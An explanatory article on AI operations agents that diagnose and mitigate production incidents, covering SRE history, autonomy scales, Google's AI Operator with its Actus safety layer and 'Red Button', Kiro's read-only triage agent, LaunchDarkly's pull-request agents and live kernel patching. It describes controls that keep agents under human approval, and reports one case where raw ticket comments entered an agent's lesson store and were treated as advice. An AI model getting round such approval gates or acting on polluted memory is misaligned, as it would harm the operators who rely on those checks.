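# AI agents that monitor, optimise and patch running software, and what becomes of the line between development and operations

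## What is an operations agent, and what work does it take over?

An operations agent is a program that uses a large language model to look after other software while people are using it. It pursues a goal, such as keeping a shop's payments working, by repeatedly observing the running software, choosing tools, and deciding whether to act, call a person or stop. Until recently, on-call engineers did this work, answering alarms at any hour. Agents now do part of it, though most published systems still only advise or investigate.

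An operations agent can act as first responder when running software fails. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a research survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), describes an invented failure in an online shop. A new release of the payment service keeps objects in a cache that has no size limit. Memory fills, the program stalls while it tries to free some, and payments slow down. The checkout service gets no answer and resends its requests, and the extra traffic slows everything further until an alarm goes off. Suppose this happens at three in the morning and an operations agent picks up the alert. It traces a few slow requests and finds that they are all waiting on the payment service. It then checks that service's recent changes, finds the previous afternoon's release, sees that memory use has climbed since then, and proposes going back to the previous version. Depending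 on the permissions the company has given it, it either wakes an engineer for approval or makes the switch itself. Google has built an agent called AI Operator for this role, according to *AI in SRE*, the company's account of its own systems by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues.

### Terms for running software

The shop's payment service is a production system, which means that real users depend on it. A mistake in a test or staging copy wouldn't stop anyone from buying something. Deployment puts a version of the code into production. Configuration is the set of values that the code reads as it runs, such as a time limit, a memory ceiling or the address of a database. An engineer can break a service by changing one of those values, without changing any code.

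Telemetry is the data a running system emits about itself. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as memory use. Logs record single events, such as error messages. A trace follows one request through all the services that handle it. In the shop, the trace links the slow checkout to the payment service. Telemetry always has gaps, because systems keep only a sample of their traces, clocks on different machines disagree, and programmers don't always log the events that turn out to matter. Zhao and colleagues add that reasoning cannot recover information the system never observed, so an agent missing that information has to take another measurement or report that it cannot tell its remaining explanations apart.

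An incident is a period in which a service misses its reliability target or is about to. The alarm is a symptom of the incident. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain of causes that an operator could have acted on. Here the root cause is the release, even if the charts look worse for the services that depend on payments.

Mitigation is any action that restores service, whether or not it removes the cause. For example, restarting the payment service restores it until memory fills again. A rollback returns to the earlier version, while a fix-forward releases a new change that repairs the current one. If the programmers put the new cache behind a feature flag, a setting that switches a path in the code on or off without a new release, somebody can turn the cache off in seconds. A live patch changes the code of a running process without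 restarting it. A canary release, in which the team first sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares its health with that of the old one, might have caught the fault before the new version reached everyone. The team would have to keep watching long enough for memory to fill. A canary release also limits the blast radius, which is how much of the system and how many users one action can harm.

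Teams judge their response to failures by mean time to mitigate, the average time until service is back. Some teams count from the start of the failure and others from its detection, so the figure is hard to interpret unless the starting point is stated.

A service-level objective, or SLO, says how reliable a service has to be, for example that it works 99.9% of the time. The error budget is the failure that this target permits, one minus the target. Over 30 days it comes to

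$$30 \times 24 \times 60 \times (1 - 0.999) = 43.2 \text{ minutes.}$$

Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a session on Google's practice, gives the same 43 minutes. If traffic is even and a fault affects one request in ten, the budget lasts ten times as long, a little over seven hours. At a target of 99.99%, a total outage can last 4.3 minutes in the month, which is barely enough time for an engineer to wake up and get to a laptop.

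*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on operations, explains why a service should not aim for 100% reliability. Extreme reliability slows new features and raises costs, and users seldom notice it because the mobile network between them and the service fails more often than the service does.

### Two jobs with opposed incentives

Companies long had developers write software and system administrators, the "operations" side, run it. Google's *Introduction* to the same book describes the conflict this caused. Developers wanted to launch features, but most outages follow some kind of change, and the operators who were on call wanted nothing to break. Operators therefore set up launch reviews, which could include a check for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers got around the reviews by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates".

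Google's solution was to give operations to software engineers. In 2003 Ben Treynor Sloss, a programmer, took over a production team of seven there and ran it the way he would have wanted to work. This grew into site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of running production systems with software engineering methods and explicit reliability targets. Google caps tickets, on-call duty and manual tasks at half of these engineers' time and expects them to spend the rest on development, much of it on software that automates the manual work. An error budget, the amount of failure that the reliability target allows, settles disputes over releases. Developers may launch while some of the budget remains, but releases can stop for the rest of the quarter once it is used up. This gives developers their own reason to launch carefully, because a botched launch leaves less of the budget for later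 ones.

A second movement came from outside Google. Allspaw and Hammond (2009), in *10 deploys per day*, told a conference how developers and operators worked together at Flickr, the photo-sharing site. One slide shows operators shouting "It's not my machines, it's your code!" and developers shouting the reverse. Allspaw and Hammond accepted that change causes most outages, but concluded that a company should make smaller, more frequent changes to lower the risk of each. Flickr's staff built and deployed the site in one step, kept unfinished features behind flags that also served as emergency switches, and gave both sides the same metrics. John Willis, whose recollections SiliconANGLE (2012) retold, credits the talk with inspiring Patrick Debois to start the first DevOps Days in Ghent later that year, and with giving him the name.

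DevOps is a loose set of practices and attitudes for breaking down the barrier between building software and running it. Google's *How SRE Relates to DevOps* presents SRE as one concrete way to apply that philosophy. Both rely on shared ownership, automated pipelines that test and release each change, and frequent small releases. At Google, product teams own their services by default, and most services never get an SRE team. Shared ownership is in tension with separation of duties, an older control under which the person who makes a change can't be the only one to approve it.

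Google estimates that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. The company does not break the figure down, and the share may differ at other firms, but there is little dispute that changes are a major cause. This matters for agents because they nearly always mitigate an incident by making another change to a live system.

### Automation before language models

Engineers tried to automate operations long before agents existed. IBM's 2001 manifesto, *autonomic computing*, took as its model the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and pupil size without conscious attention. IBM proposed building computers that would maintain themselves in the same way. In 2003, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess described the aim as systems that manage themselves according to an administrator's goals, and called it a grand challenge that would take a long worldwide effort.

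The core of IBM's design was a control loop, which O'Reilly's *Foundations of Autonomic Computing* explains. The loop monitors a resource through sensors, analyses the readings to see whether anything needs correcting, plans the correction, and executes it through "effectors", which translate the plan into commands the resource accepts. A diagram in IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) adds a store of knowledge to these four steps. Zhao and colleagues treat today's agents as an extension of this loop.

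A narrower version of the idea came into everyday use. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, a team declares the state it wants, such as five copies of the payment service at a given version. A controller keeps comparing that declaration with what is running, and starts a new copy when one fails. Autoscalers adjust the number of copies to the load. If a simple autoscaler has a target of 60% processor use and ten copies are running at 90%, it will raise the number to fifteen, since 10 × 90 / 60 = 15.

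These controllers would not have fixed the shop's problem. When a copy of the payment service runs out of memory and crashes, the controller starts a fresh copy of the same faulty release, because the team declared that version. An autoscaler that responds to load may add more copies of it. Both follow their rules correctly, but the rules do not cover a fault in the declaration itself.

Such cases went to a person with a playbook, a written set of steps for a given kind of alert. Google found that repairs took roughly a third as long with a playbook as with improvising. A good part of incident response seems to consist of reading instructions and applying them to the case at hand, which a language model can attempt.

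### What a language model adds, and what it costs

Operations teams used machine learning before language models, under the label AIOps. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on language models in this field, list several weaknesses of these earlier tools. Engineers had to convert raw logs into structured features before a model could use them. A model trained on one system did badly on another, or on the same system after a minor change. Each model did one task, so finding the faulty component and explaining the fault could take two models. A language model reads raw log lines and incident notes, answers several kinds of question, writes scripts and calls tools.

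Researchers expected gains for the reasons in that list, but it includes no measured gains. Zhao and colleagues report that using language models to find anomalies directly in logs or metrics brings mixed gains at high cost. They prefer to have cheap specialised detectors monitor the metrics, and to have the language model interpret alerts, connect them with recent changes and playbooks, and choose what to examine next.

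Picking the next thing to examine is, in their view, what makes a system an agent, more than its ability to produce fluent text. A fixed pipeline takes the same path through every incident. An agent might hold three explanations for the slow payments (a surge of customers, a failing database, the afternoon's release) and choose the query that would rule out two of them. Zhao and colleagues put the agent's choice at each moment into a formula, which in simpler notation reads

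$$d \sim \pi(C, E, M, K, T, P).$$

The decision $d$ can be a query, a test, an action, a call to a person or a stop. The agent chooses it using a rule, $\pi$, based on the candidate causes $C$, the evidence gathered so far $E$, the map $M$ of which service depends on which, background knowledge $K$, the available tools $T$ and the permissions $P$. If the decision is an action, it must belong to the set of actions that need no new human decision. More evidence can rule out candidate causes, but it never adds to the set of permitted actions, however sure the agent becomes.

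The sign $\sim$ means that the decision is drawn from a range of possible ones, so an agent given the same alert and the same evidence can act differently on different occasions. An engineer can read a controller's rules and work out in advance what it will do with a given reading, but nobody can do that for a language model. Papapanagiotou and colleagues count the model's probabilistic working among its advantages, but they also warn that an agent's error in production can spread faster and further than a human operator's. The agent's explanation of the payment failure may be coherent and persuasive and still identify the wrong release as the cause.

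### Five degrees of authority

How much an agent can work out is separate from what it is allowed to do. An agent that is very good at investigating faults may not be allowed to change anything, while a crude script restarts servers without asking. We divide permission into five degrees, and the two right-hand columns of the table match these to the numbered levels that Google and the survey use.

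| Degree | What the agent does | What a person does | Google's level | Zhao and colleagues' level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Summarises evidence and recommends | Selects the evidence, decides and acts | L1 | L1 |
| Read-only investigation | Chooses its own queries, changes nothing | Judges the findings and makes every change | L1 | L2 |
| Approved action | Prepares a change and carries it out after approval | Approves each change | L2 | L3 |
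| Bounded autonomous action | Makes certain kinds of change without asking | Sets the limits, handles the exceptions | L3 | L4 |
| Full autonomy | Handles whole incidents, including unfamiliar ones, and changes its plan as it goes | Takes no part in the single incident | L4 | none |

The two scales use the same numbers for different degrees of autonomy, and confusing them can be dangerous. At level 2, the survey's agent cannot change production at all, while Google's can make a change once a person has agreed. At level 3, the survey still requires a human decision for every action, but Google drops that requirement for well-defined cases. At level 4, the survey's agent can take only reversible actions that people approved beforehand, while Google's devises its own sequence of steps in situations no playbook covers.

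Both scales also have a level 0, below the five degrees. In Google's scale, it means manual work, although the table assigns monitoring to automation even at that level. For Zhao and colleagues, it means a model that scores or ranks data it is given. Google's table is also easy to misread because its "Mitigate" column refers to the function that the accompanying text calls approval. At level 2, "Human" in that column means that a person approves the change, but the system still carries it out.

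An agent can have different degrees of autonomy in different tasks. Google's AI Operator, for instance, needs approval for critical operations but acts alone in minor incidents. Google's levels describe the authority that the company grants an agent, whereas Zhao and colleagues grade the strongest behaviour that a system showed in an evaluation. By that standard, only two of the 22 systems they audited could change running software.

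## How does an agent get from an alert to a change?

An operations agent works in a loop that starts with an alert. The agent gathers evidence, compares possible explanations, picks a mitigation, submits it to a safety check, carries it out and sees whether the service has recovered. If it hasn't, the agent tries something else or calls a person. Few published agents complete the loop. Google's AI Operator can, but an agent that Amazon's Kiro team runs mostly stops at a diagnosis, and three agents at the software company LaunchDarkly stop at a proposed code change.

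The failing payment service in the online shop can illustrate each step, with invented numbers. Suppose the release went out at 3 p.m., its cache grows by 250 megabytes an hour, and each copy of the service has 3 gigabytes of spare memory. Each copy then runs out of memory after twelve hours, at 3 a.m.

### The alert

Customers feel the delay at checkout, so checkout's alarm will probably go off first, followed closely by one from payments. If every alarm starts an agent, two agents will investigate the same fault. iLert, a German company that sells incident-response software, uses a cheap model to check whether the services raising the alarms depend on each other, as its chief executive explains in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*.

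Alerts can come from user complaints as well as telemetry. Google also runs Detectr, which reads support tickets, forum posts and social media, groups similar complaints, discards the irrelevant groups and writes an outage report. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe it as a backstop for new kinds of failure that no metric alarm covers. If the shop's engineers had never set an alarm on checkout latency, complaints about a frozen payment page might be the only sign of trouble.

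Engineers typically have five minutes to acknowledge a page, the call that an alarm sends to whoever is on duty, according to InfoQ (2026). Yildiz says that iLert's more demanding customers acknowledge within two minutes, and he allows two more for somebody woken at 3 a.m. to get to a laptop. He therefore wants his agent to finish its root-cause analysis within four minutes, so that the result is ready when the engineer sits down, but some analyses take ten. iLert also can't measure well how often the analyses are right, because responders rarely press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

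### Gathering the evidence

At Google, a separate system called AI Alert does the first search, intercepting an alert before it reaches an engineer. It has about two minutes to query monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and the dependency map in parallel, and to look for similar past incidents. It attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the source data, but cannot change anything. For the shop, it might return traces of the slow checkouts, a graph of the payment service's memory use, the afternoon's release and a note about last year's database failure.

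Access to this material seems to matter more than clever reasoning about it. Zhao and colleagues cite comparisons in production that attribute much of an agent's advantage to the extra evidence it fetches rather than to better reasoning over the same inputs. An agent that cannot see the release log will struggle with the payment failure, however good its model is.

Evidence can also mislead, and retries are a good example. Suppose customers generate 500 payment calls a second, checkout resends a call up to twice when it times out, and 40% of attempts time out. The payment service then receives

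$$500 \times (1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2) = 780 \text{ calls a second.}$$

The extra load makes more calls time out, which causes more retries. On a traffic chart, the 56% rise looks like a rush of customers. But the number of distinct orders has not changed, so an agent that counts orders as well as calls can tell retries from new demand.

Zhao and colleagues want each fact stored with the component it concerns, the time range, the query that produced it and the software version. The version matters because log formats change between releases, and an agent may mistake a new format for a change in the software's behaviour. They also want missing data marked as missing, because otherwise a service that logs everything looks more suspicious than one that logs nothing.

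Designers disagree about how closely to direct the search. Yildiz told SE Radio that iLert began with a prompt of more than a thousand lines describing the steps that usually led to success, but now gives the model a goal and lets it choose the method. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that Flow-of-Action, a research agent that follows written operating procedures, identified the faulty component in 64% of test cases, against 35.5% for an agent that chose its steps freely. Their 2025 test used deliberately injected faults. Stronger models may need less guidance, but Yildiz offers no comparable measurement of the effect of iLert's change.

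### Comparing explanations

Each of the three candidate causes for the slow payments predicts something that the agent can look up.

| Explanation | What else should be true | What the agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| A surge of customers | More distinct orders than usual | Orders are flat, only repeated calls have risen |
| A failing database | Payment traces show slow queries | Queries are fast, and the time goes on pauses inside the payment program |
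| The afternoon's release | Memory started to climb after the deployment | Memory on every copy has climbed since three o'clock |

Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping such a record throughout the investigation. For every candidate, it should list the evidence for and against, any symptoms it doesn't explain, and the observation that would best distinguish it from the other candidates. Without the record, the agent tends to base all its later queries on the first plausible idea. Database logs usually contain something odd, so an agent that suspected the database at the start could spend ten minutes reading them and find apparent support for its suspicion even if the fault was elsewhere.

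The agent also uses the record to decide when to stop investigating. In their view, it should stop once the evidence distinguishes between the candidate causes, and escalate if no available evidence can. If the payment service doesn't report its memory use, most of the agent's evidence against the release is the timing, and many other things can change in twelve hours.

AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how Google's engineers handled similar incidents. It can draw on findings from conventional monitoring tools, on playbooks and on "skills", which describe how to mitigate a particular problem. For complicated cases, it starts sub-agents. Its designers keep the text the model handles at each step as short as possible, because in a long incident the model can lose track of the context or invent things.

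An engineer can follow all this on a screen, comment on any step and redirect the agent. In a companion post, Malesevic and Heiser say an agent must explain what it did and which options it considered and rejected. For the payment failure, the most useful part of that explanation would probably be why the agent rejected a restart.

### Restart or rollback?

Restarting the service at three in the morning empties the memory, stops the pauses and clears the alarm within minutes, but it leaves the fault in place. The fresh copies run the same release, and their caches grow at the same 250 megabytes an hour. The service will fail again by three in the afternoon, or earlier, since daytime traffic fills the cache faster. The restart also destroys the evidence of what filled the memory unless somebody saves a copy first, so the next investigator sees only a healthy service and an alarm that has cleared.

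In a simulated incident that Google Cloud published, the Gemini model proposes a restart, and an engineer named Ramón reviews the plan and types "SGTM [sounds good to me], execute the restart." Ramón's job is to check that the action makes sense and is safe. In the shop, a tired reviewer could easily approve a restart just because it is safe, without checking that it makes sense. The restart would be harmless and would appear to work.

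A rollback removes the cause, because the earlier version of the payment service has no unlimited cache, but it carries more risk than a restart. Google Cloud warns that a rollback is generally safe but not in every state of the system. For example, if the afternoon's release had also started saving payments in a new format, the earlier version might be unable to read them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that when changes are frequent, a rollback can also remove a security patch or bug fix made after the faulty change.

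If a rollback takes twenty minutes and orders are piling up, an agent may be right to restart the service first and then roll it back, provided it records the restart as a stopgap and keeps the incident open. If the programmers had built a feature flag for the cache, using it would be faster than either action.

The agent has to specify exactly which action to take. When Google tests its agents, it gives no credit for a suggestion to "roll back" unless the agent names the right program and version. InfoQ describes Google's mitigation playbooks as instructions that an agent's software assembles for each incident, including the command to run and the steps for verifying that it worked.

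### Google's safety check

AI Operator cannot run the rollback itself and has to send a request to a separate service called Actus. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also call this service the Actuation Agent and the Mitigation Safety Verification Agent. Those names are misleading, because Actus is meant to apply fixed safety rules that people control, even when the model behind AI Operator changes. Google described the arrangement in a white paper that Devineni's *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint* dates to 28 May 2026.

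Actus keeps a register of permitted actions, such as draining traffic from a site or adding capacity, and shows an agent only those that apply to its case. The agent cannot write its own command. If the register includes a rollback, the agent requests it, and Actus fills in the details to produce a concrete plan.

Actus then starts its checks with a dry run, which predicts what the change would do and how much of the system it could affect, without changing anything. For the shop, a dry run should show how many copies of the payment service would stop at once and whether the others could handle 780 calls a second. Google requires every tool that agents use to support dry runs.

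Actus also checks that the action targets an open incident, so it blocks an agent that mistakenly tries to roll back the search service when nothing is wrong there. It also checks for actions already in progress. Suppose the checkout alarm started a second agent, which is now moving traffic away from the site where the rollback would take place. Either action might be safe alone, but together they could leave too few working copies.

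An action's risk also depends on when the agent takes it. Google's risk assessment accounts for other deployments under way, the remaining error budget, other active incidents and the time of day. Removing a site from the rotation may be harmless on a quiet night but dangerous when the region is busiest. According to the companion post, a separate system labels past incidents by risk category, and agents can consult these labels before choosing a mitigation.

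When an agent asks to act without approval but Actus detects a high risk or an abnormal state of production, Actus requires approval and sends the request to an engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Actus adding an approval requirement in this way, but not removing one.

Google adds some protections outside this sequence. Agents have their own identities and get access only when a task needs it. If they used their developers' standing credentials, a single bad prompt could take down systems worldwide. Rate limits and automatic cut-offs stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. For the worst cases, engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or require every agent to get approval before acting. However, pausing a rollback halfway leaves some copies of the payment service on each version, which an engineer then has to sort out during an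 outage.

AI Operator handles minor incidents alone and needs a person's approval for critical operations, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say where the line between the two falls. They ultimately want agents to fix routine, predictable incidents alone, such as a local shortage of capacity or a known, temporary task failure. A fault that stops a shop from taking payments is hardly minor, so the payment rollback would presumably wait for an engineer's approval.

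None of these checks tests whether the diagnosis is right. Restarting the payment service would pass them all, because it is a standard action, there is an open incident, nobody else is working on the service, and the risk is low. Actus limits the damage a wrong action can do, but the agent has to find out another way whether the action was right.

### When is the incident over?

After a mitigation, AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert has cleared by then, the loop ends. If not, the agent investigates again, taking the failed attempt into account, and forms a new plan.

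The payment failure shows the weakness of relying on the alert to confirm a fix. Suppose the agent restarts the service and waits ten minutes. The cache grows by about 42 megabytes, or 1.4% of the spare memory, which has no visible effect on latency. The alert stays clear, the agent finishes, and a new incident opens in the afternoon. A longer wait would help only if it lasted half a day. The agent would do better to compare the memory curve with that of the earlier version, because the leak shows in the slope long before it shows in the level.

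Zhao and colleagues insist that a tool's report of success does not establish recovery. They want conditions for the service-level objective and other signs of health to be written down before the change, and they want the agent to reverse the change if those conditions fail. In the shop, the incident ends only when checkout meets its objective again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable length.

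The queues can take a while to clear. If 90,000 payments are waiting when the rollback finishes, and the repaired service can handle 800 a second while customers send 500, the backlog shrinks by 300 a second and clears in five minutes. During that time, the latency of new calls may look normal while people who ordered earlier are still waiting for a confirmation. For a memory leak, a careful agent would also confirm that memory use levels off on the earlier version. If it keeps climbing, the release was not the cause, or not the only one.

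A second attempt is harder than the first, because the first has altered the system. The copies are new, their caches are empty, and some of the original evidence is gone. STRATUS, one of the two research systems in Zhao and colleagues' audit that could change running software, treats a repair as a transaction it can undo, so a failed attempt should not leave the service worse off. This guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the system during the repair, that undoing a change faithfully restores the earlier state, and that the risk of each action has a limit. The second assumption is hard to meet for a payment service, because rolling back the software does not refund a customer who paid twice. STRATUS has results from interactive benchmarks but none from production.

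AI Operator escalates immediately if it can't find the cause or if the case falls outside its safe limits. It posts its investigation history in the incident record so that the engineer doesn't have to start again. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it has run in thousands of incidents, but they don't give the share it resolved without help. The time savings they report come from tools that assist human responders. In one case they show, the agent got the cause wrong and failed to mitigate the incident. A second model then criticised its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it.

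### Kiro's agent stops at the diagnosis

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu) describes a triage agent built by a team at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The team runs the service that carries users' requests to the language models, and it built the agent on Kiro's own command-line program, so this is also a vendor's account of its own product. The account begins with an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's answers were stalling partway through. A dispatcher program watches the ticket queue and starts a separate session for each ticket. Thirteen minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, the agent had posted a diagnosis that linked every claim to the query behind it. The engineer on call read it and chose the next step by typing one sentence.

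The agent's diagnosis narrowed the search considerably but still named two possible causes, a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity, although Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every competing explanation. The engineer was left to choose between escalating and fixing the bug. The investigation's speed was typical. In a representative month, the agent completed about 250 investigations unattended, with a median time of 13.6 minutes.

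An investigation from a week earlier is better evidence of the agent's value. An alarm suggested that a new model was short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the record of where its request had gone and found that 96.5% came from two of the isolated groups of servers, while the other groups had none. That pointed to uneven quotas, and checking them exposed a bug in a system that the service depended on. Somarouthu concedes that an engineer could have done this too, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

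Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. They are safe to repeat and easy to run in parallel, and the team can put controls on the remaining 3.1%. Counting calls doesn't measure how much harm those few writes could do, so the team limits that harm through permissions. Each unattended session is read-only by default, gets credentials that cover only its declared task, and receives an error if it asks for administrator rights. Under these limits, an agent could not restart the payment service even if it concluded that a restart was needed.

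The team sets rules for each action. In a single week it told the agent to draft code changes without asking permission, because an engineer reviews each one anyway, and to leave resolving tickets and changing their severity to people. The agent increasingly drafts fixes and adjusts alarm thresholds, always subject to mandatory human review. In the shop's case, it would post the release as the likely cause and recommend a rollback, and the outage would last until somebody read the ticket and acted. If the shop has a 99.99% availability target, a total outage as long as the median investigation would use about three times the month's error budget.

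Somarouthu's team guides its agent with playbooks, a middle course between writing a thousand-line prompt and letting the agent decide how to proceed. The agent sees an index of 107 playbooks and opens only the one that fits the ticket. In Somarouthu's experience, putting them all into the prompt stops working at about ten playbooks, because instructions for alarms that never went off fill the context. A written rule that the agent must test competing explanations before it states a conclusion helped more than any better model. For hard judgments, the team asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

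The agent also learns from corrections, and this has gone wrong. When a session was interrupted, the software that captures lessons saved raw ticket comments as corrections, and the agent treated them as operational advice in later sessions. The team now validates each entry before saving it and prunes the store every night. In another case, an outdated line from a reference document appeared in several tickets before a person noticed.

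### LaunchDarkly's agents stop at a proposed fix

*Stories from the Factory Floor* (Salem, 2026) describes how the platform team at LaunchDarkly, which sells software for managing feature flags, uses agents to get from an alert to an open pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review. A triage agent investigates the alert. If it is at least moderately confident that the incident is real and that something can be done, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket in Jira. A validator agent rechecks the evidence and the plan against the original alert, and can approve, rewrite or reject the plan. An implementation agent then makes the change and asks the engineer on call to review it.

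Passing work between the agents was harder than building them. In Salem's first version, the triage agent added an emoji to a chat message to trigger the next agent. This worked in demonstrations when a person added the emoji. In real use the trigger was unreliable, and when it failed, the work stalled with no record to retry from. The agents now hand over work through the ticket, which remains in a known state if a step fails.

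Five alerts about one error could produce five nearly identical pull requests, so each failure gets a key made from its stable parts, such as the service, the monitor and the error message without its changing numbers. Every agent checks for that key before it adds anything. (Kiro's agents share a tracker for the same reason, and the team responsible gets a single ticket even when ten agents look at the same incident.) Salem also separates tickets that a person has declined from those still waiting for a person. If both had the same status, the system would suppress the next alert about a problem that nobody had looked at yet.

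Triage and validation run on a stronger, more expensive model. Implementation runs on a cheaper one, because by then the plan names the files to change. Because triage and validation are separate, the agent that finds a problem does not approve its own remedy. However, the two agents may not be fully independent. Zhao and colleagues warn that several agents can share the same false assumption, in which case their agreement adds no evidence. The validator reduces this risk by re-examining the original evidence, though using a different model from the one used for triage might help more.

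The process stops at the pull request because the team wants to delegate mechanical work but make the judgments itself. Unsafe, ambiguous or recurring fixes go to a "Waiting" column with a comment on what a person should check. The implementation agent can open pull requests only in the code repositories on its list, so a plan that needs any other repository stalls. Work on failed interface tests also stalls, because the agents cannot yet reach the screenshots and traces that would explain the failures. Because a real employee had to authorise the connection to the code host, the agents' pull requests appear under that employee's name, which weakens the record of who did what.

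For the payment service, LaunchDarkly's agents would propose a size limit for the cache. Unlike the rollback, this fix-forward keeps whatever else was good about the release. But it doesn't help customers until the change is reviewed and deployed, so somebody would still have to restart the service or roll it back in the meantime. The process also doesn't directly check whether the service has recovered. A ticket counts as fixed once an engineer merges the change. If the fix fails, the team finds out when the same alert comes back, and the system then escalates it. Salem gives no figures for how many pull requests engineers accept.

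Amazon Web Services demonstrates a similar route with its own products. Its DevOps Agent finds the cause of an incident and writes a mitigation plan, which becomes the instructions for an unattended session of Kiro's command-line program. That session opens a pull request for a person to review. It has permission to write files and run commands, which the Kiro team's own agent does not have when it uses the same program to investigate production. The session works on code in a build service, so its changes reach customers only after review and deployment.

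Salem's team wants to use its agents earlier in the process, to decide whether a rise in errors justifies paging an engineer. At present, an engineer may get a page even if the triage agent misjudges the alert. After the change, if an agent wrongly decided against a page at 3 a.m., no engineer would know that checkout had slowed down.

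## How can software be changed while it is running?

Engineers and agents can change running software in five ways, from shallowest to deepest: restart, scale or redirect it; change a setting; go back to an earlier version; release a repaired version; or patch the code of the running process. The shallow changes are quick but usually leave the fault in place. Today, "autonomous patching" mostly means that an agent writes a code change for a repaired release, then a person reviews the change and a pipeline deploys it.

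The times below are rough ones for an ordinary web service, except for live patching, where they come from Linux.

| Means | Time to take effect | What it can repair | What it leaves behind | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart, scale or redirect traffic | Seconds to minutes | Full memory, stuck programs, overload, a bad machine | The faulty code and settings | Remove the extra copies or send traffic back; a restart has no undo |
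| Configuration or feature flag | Seconds | Wrong limits or addresses, faults in a path that has a switch | The faulty code, now idle | Restore the old value |
| Rollback | Minutes | Faults that arrived with a recent release | Data that the newer version wrote | Deploy the newer version again |
| Repaired release | Under an hour to days, mostly review and testing | Any fault in the code that somebody can diagnose | Data that the fault already damaged | Roll back |
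| Live patch | Milliseconds to seconds, once somebody has built it | Small faults inside functions | The old program on disk, which returns at the next restart | Send calls back to the old function |

### From restarts to repaired releases

Restarting, scaling and redirecting don't change the code, and which of these an agent can do depends on the platform. Zhao and colleagues note that a company renting "serverless" functions, where the cloud provider decides which machine runs the code, generally can't restart a particular copy. It can change how many copies run at once or return to an earlier version. Scaling can also do harm. If each copy of a service opens 20 database connections and the database accepts 200, ten copies use them all, and an agent that adds five more to relieve an overload will only produce connection errors.

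Agents that are allowed to act on production systems, such as Google's AI Operator, mostly make these shallower changes. Nissist and STRATUS are the only audited research systems that can change running software. Nissist executes only the steps of a troubleshooting guide that existing tools support, and passes the rest to an engineer.

Configuration changes and feature flags are risky because they take effect quickly. A wrong value can reach every running copy at once unless the team rolls settings out gradually, as it would a release. A flag also helps only if a programmer has already built one around the part that fails.

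A rollback fixes a fault only if an earlier version doesn't have it. The previous version will be free of a fault introduced yesterday, but a security hole may have been in every version for ten years, in which case somebody has to write new code.

New code normally goes through review, a build, tests and a canary release. In an emergency, teams shorten this process. Suppose the build takes 10 minutes, the full tests 60 and the canary 120, for a total of 190 minutes. If the team ran only a small set of tests for 5 minutes and cut the canary to 10, the same fix could be out in 25 minutes. But the team would lose the chance to catch faults that develop slowly, such as the leak in the payment cache.

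The agents at LaunchDarkly and in Amazon's demonstration work on repaired releases. They are autonomous only in writing the patch, so "autonomous patching" somewhat overstates what they do.

### Redirecting calls to new code

Patching a running process is worth the trouble when a restart would destroy something valuable. An online shop that runs ten copies of its payment service can usually replace them one at a time without customers noticing. Replacing the kernel, the core of an operating system, means rebooting the machine, which drops its network connections and closes its programs. Administrators therefore put off security updates, even though more than 90% of attacks exploit known vulnerabilities, according to a 2004 estimate cited in Arnold and Kaashoek's *Ksplice*.

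Ksplice patches Linux kernels without a reboot. To add a missing check to a function, for example, it loads the corrected function into memory next to the old one and writes a jump instruction over the old one's first bytes. Later calls still go to the old address, where the jump sends them to the new code. This adds a few processor cycles. To undo the patch, Ksplice removes the jump. Linux now has live patching built in, and *Livepatch*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a similar redirection through a hook that the compiler places near the start of each function. The kernel can't patch functions that lack the hook.

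Source code alone doesn't show which functions a patch must replace, because compilers often copy the body of a short function into the functions that call it. Of the 64 security patches Arnold and Kaashoek tested, 20 changed a function that the compiler had copied in this way, although programmers had asked for this in only four of those cases. If a patch misses one of the copies, old and new code may follow different rules for locking the same data and corrupt it. Ksplice therefore compiles the kernel twice, with and without the patch, and replaces every function whose compiled form differs.

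It also compares the unpatched build with the code in memory, byte by byte, and gives up if it finds an unexpected difference. This comparison solves a second problem. In one Linux kernel, 7.9% of the symbols (the names of functions and variables) share their name with another symbol, so a patch that refers to "debug" could mean either of two variables. The running code already contains the right address, in the form of a distance. If an instruction at address $P$ refers to a variable at address $S$, it stores

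$$v = A + S - P,$$

where $A$ is a small constant that the compiler chose. Ksplice can read $v$, $A$ and $P$, so it computes $S = v + P - A$. With invented values of $v = 496$, $P = 1000$ and $A = -4$, the variable is at address 1500.

When an agent writes a patch from the code repository, the source may not match the code that is running. Ksplice has the same problem, so it checks the running code it is about to change and stops if that code doesn't match the source.

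### Waiting until nobody is inside the old code

A jump at the start of a function doesn't redirect a thread (one of the program's parallel strands of work) that is already halfway through the function. If the old and new versions use different locks, switching while that thread is still running the old one could corrupt data.

Before replacing a function, Ksplice stops all the processors for about 0.7 milliseconds and checks every thread. It makes the replacement only if no thread is executing the old function or has it on its stack, the list of unfinished calls the thread will return to. Otherwise, it lets the machine resume, tries again shortly afterwards, and abandons the update after several failures. Ksplice cannot automatically replace functions that are always on some thread's stack, such as the scheduler, where sleeping threads wait.

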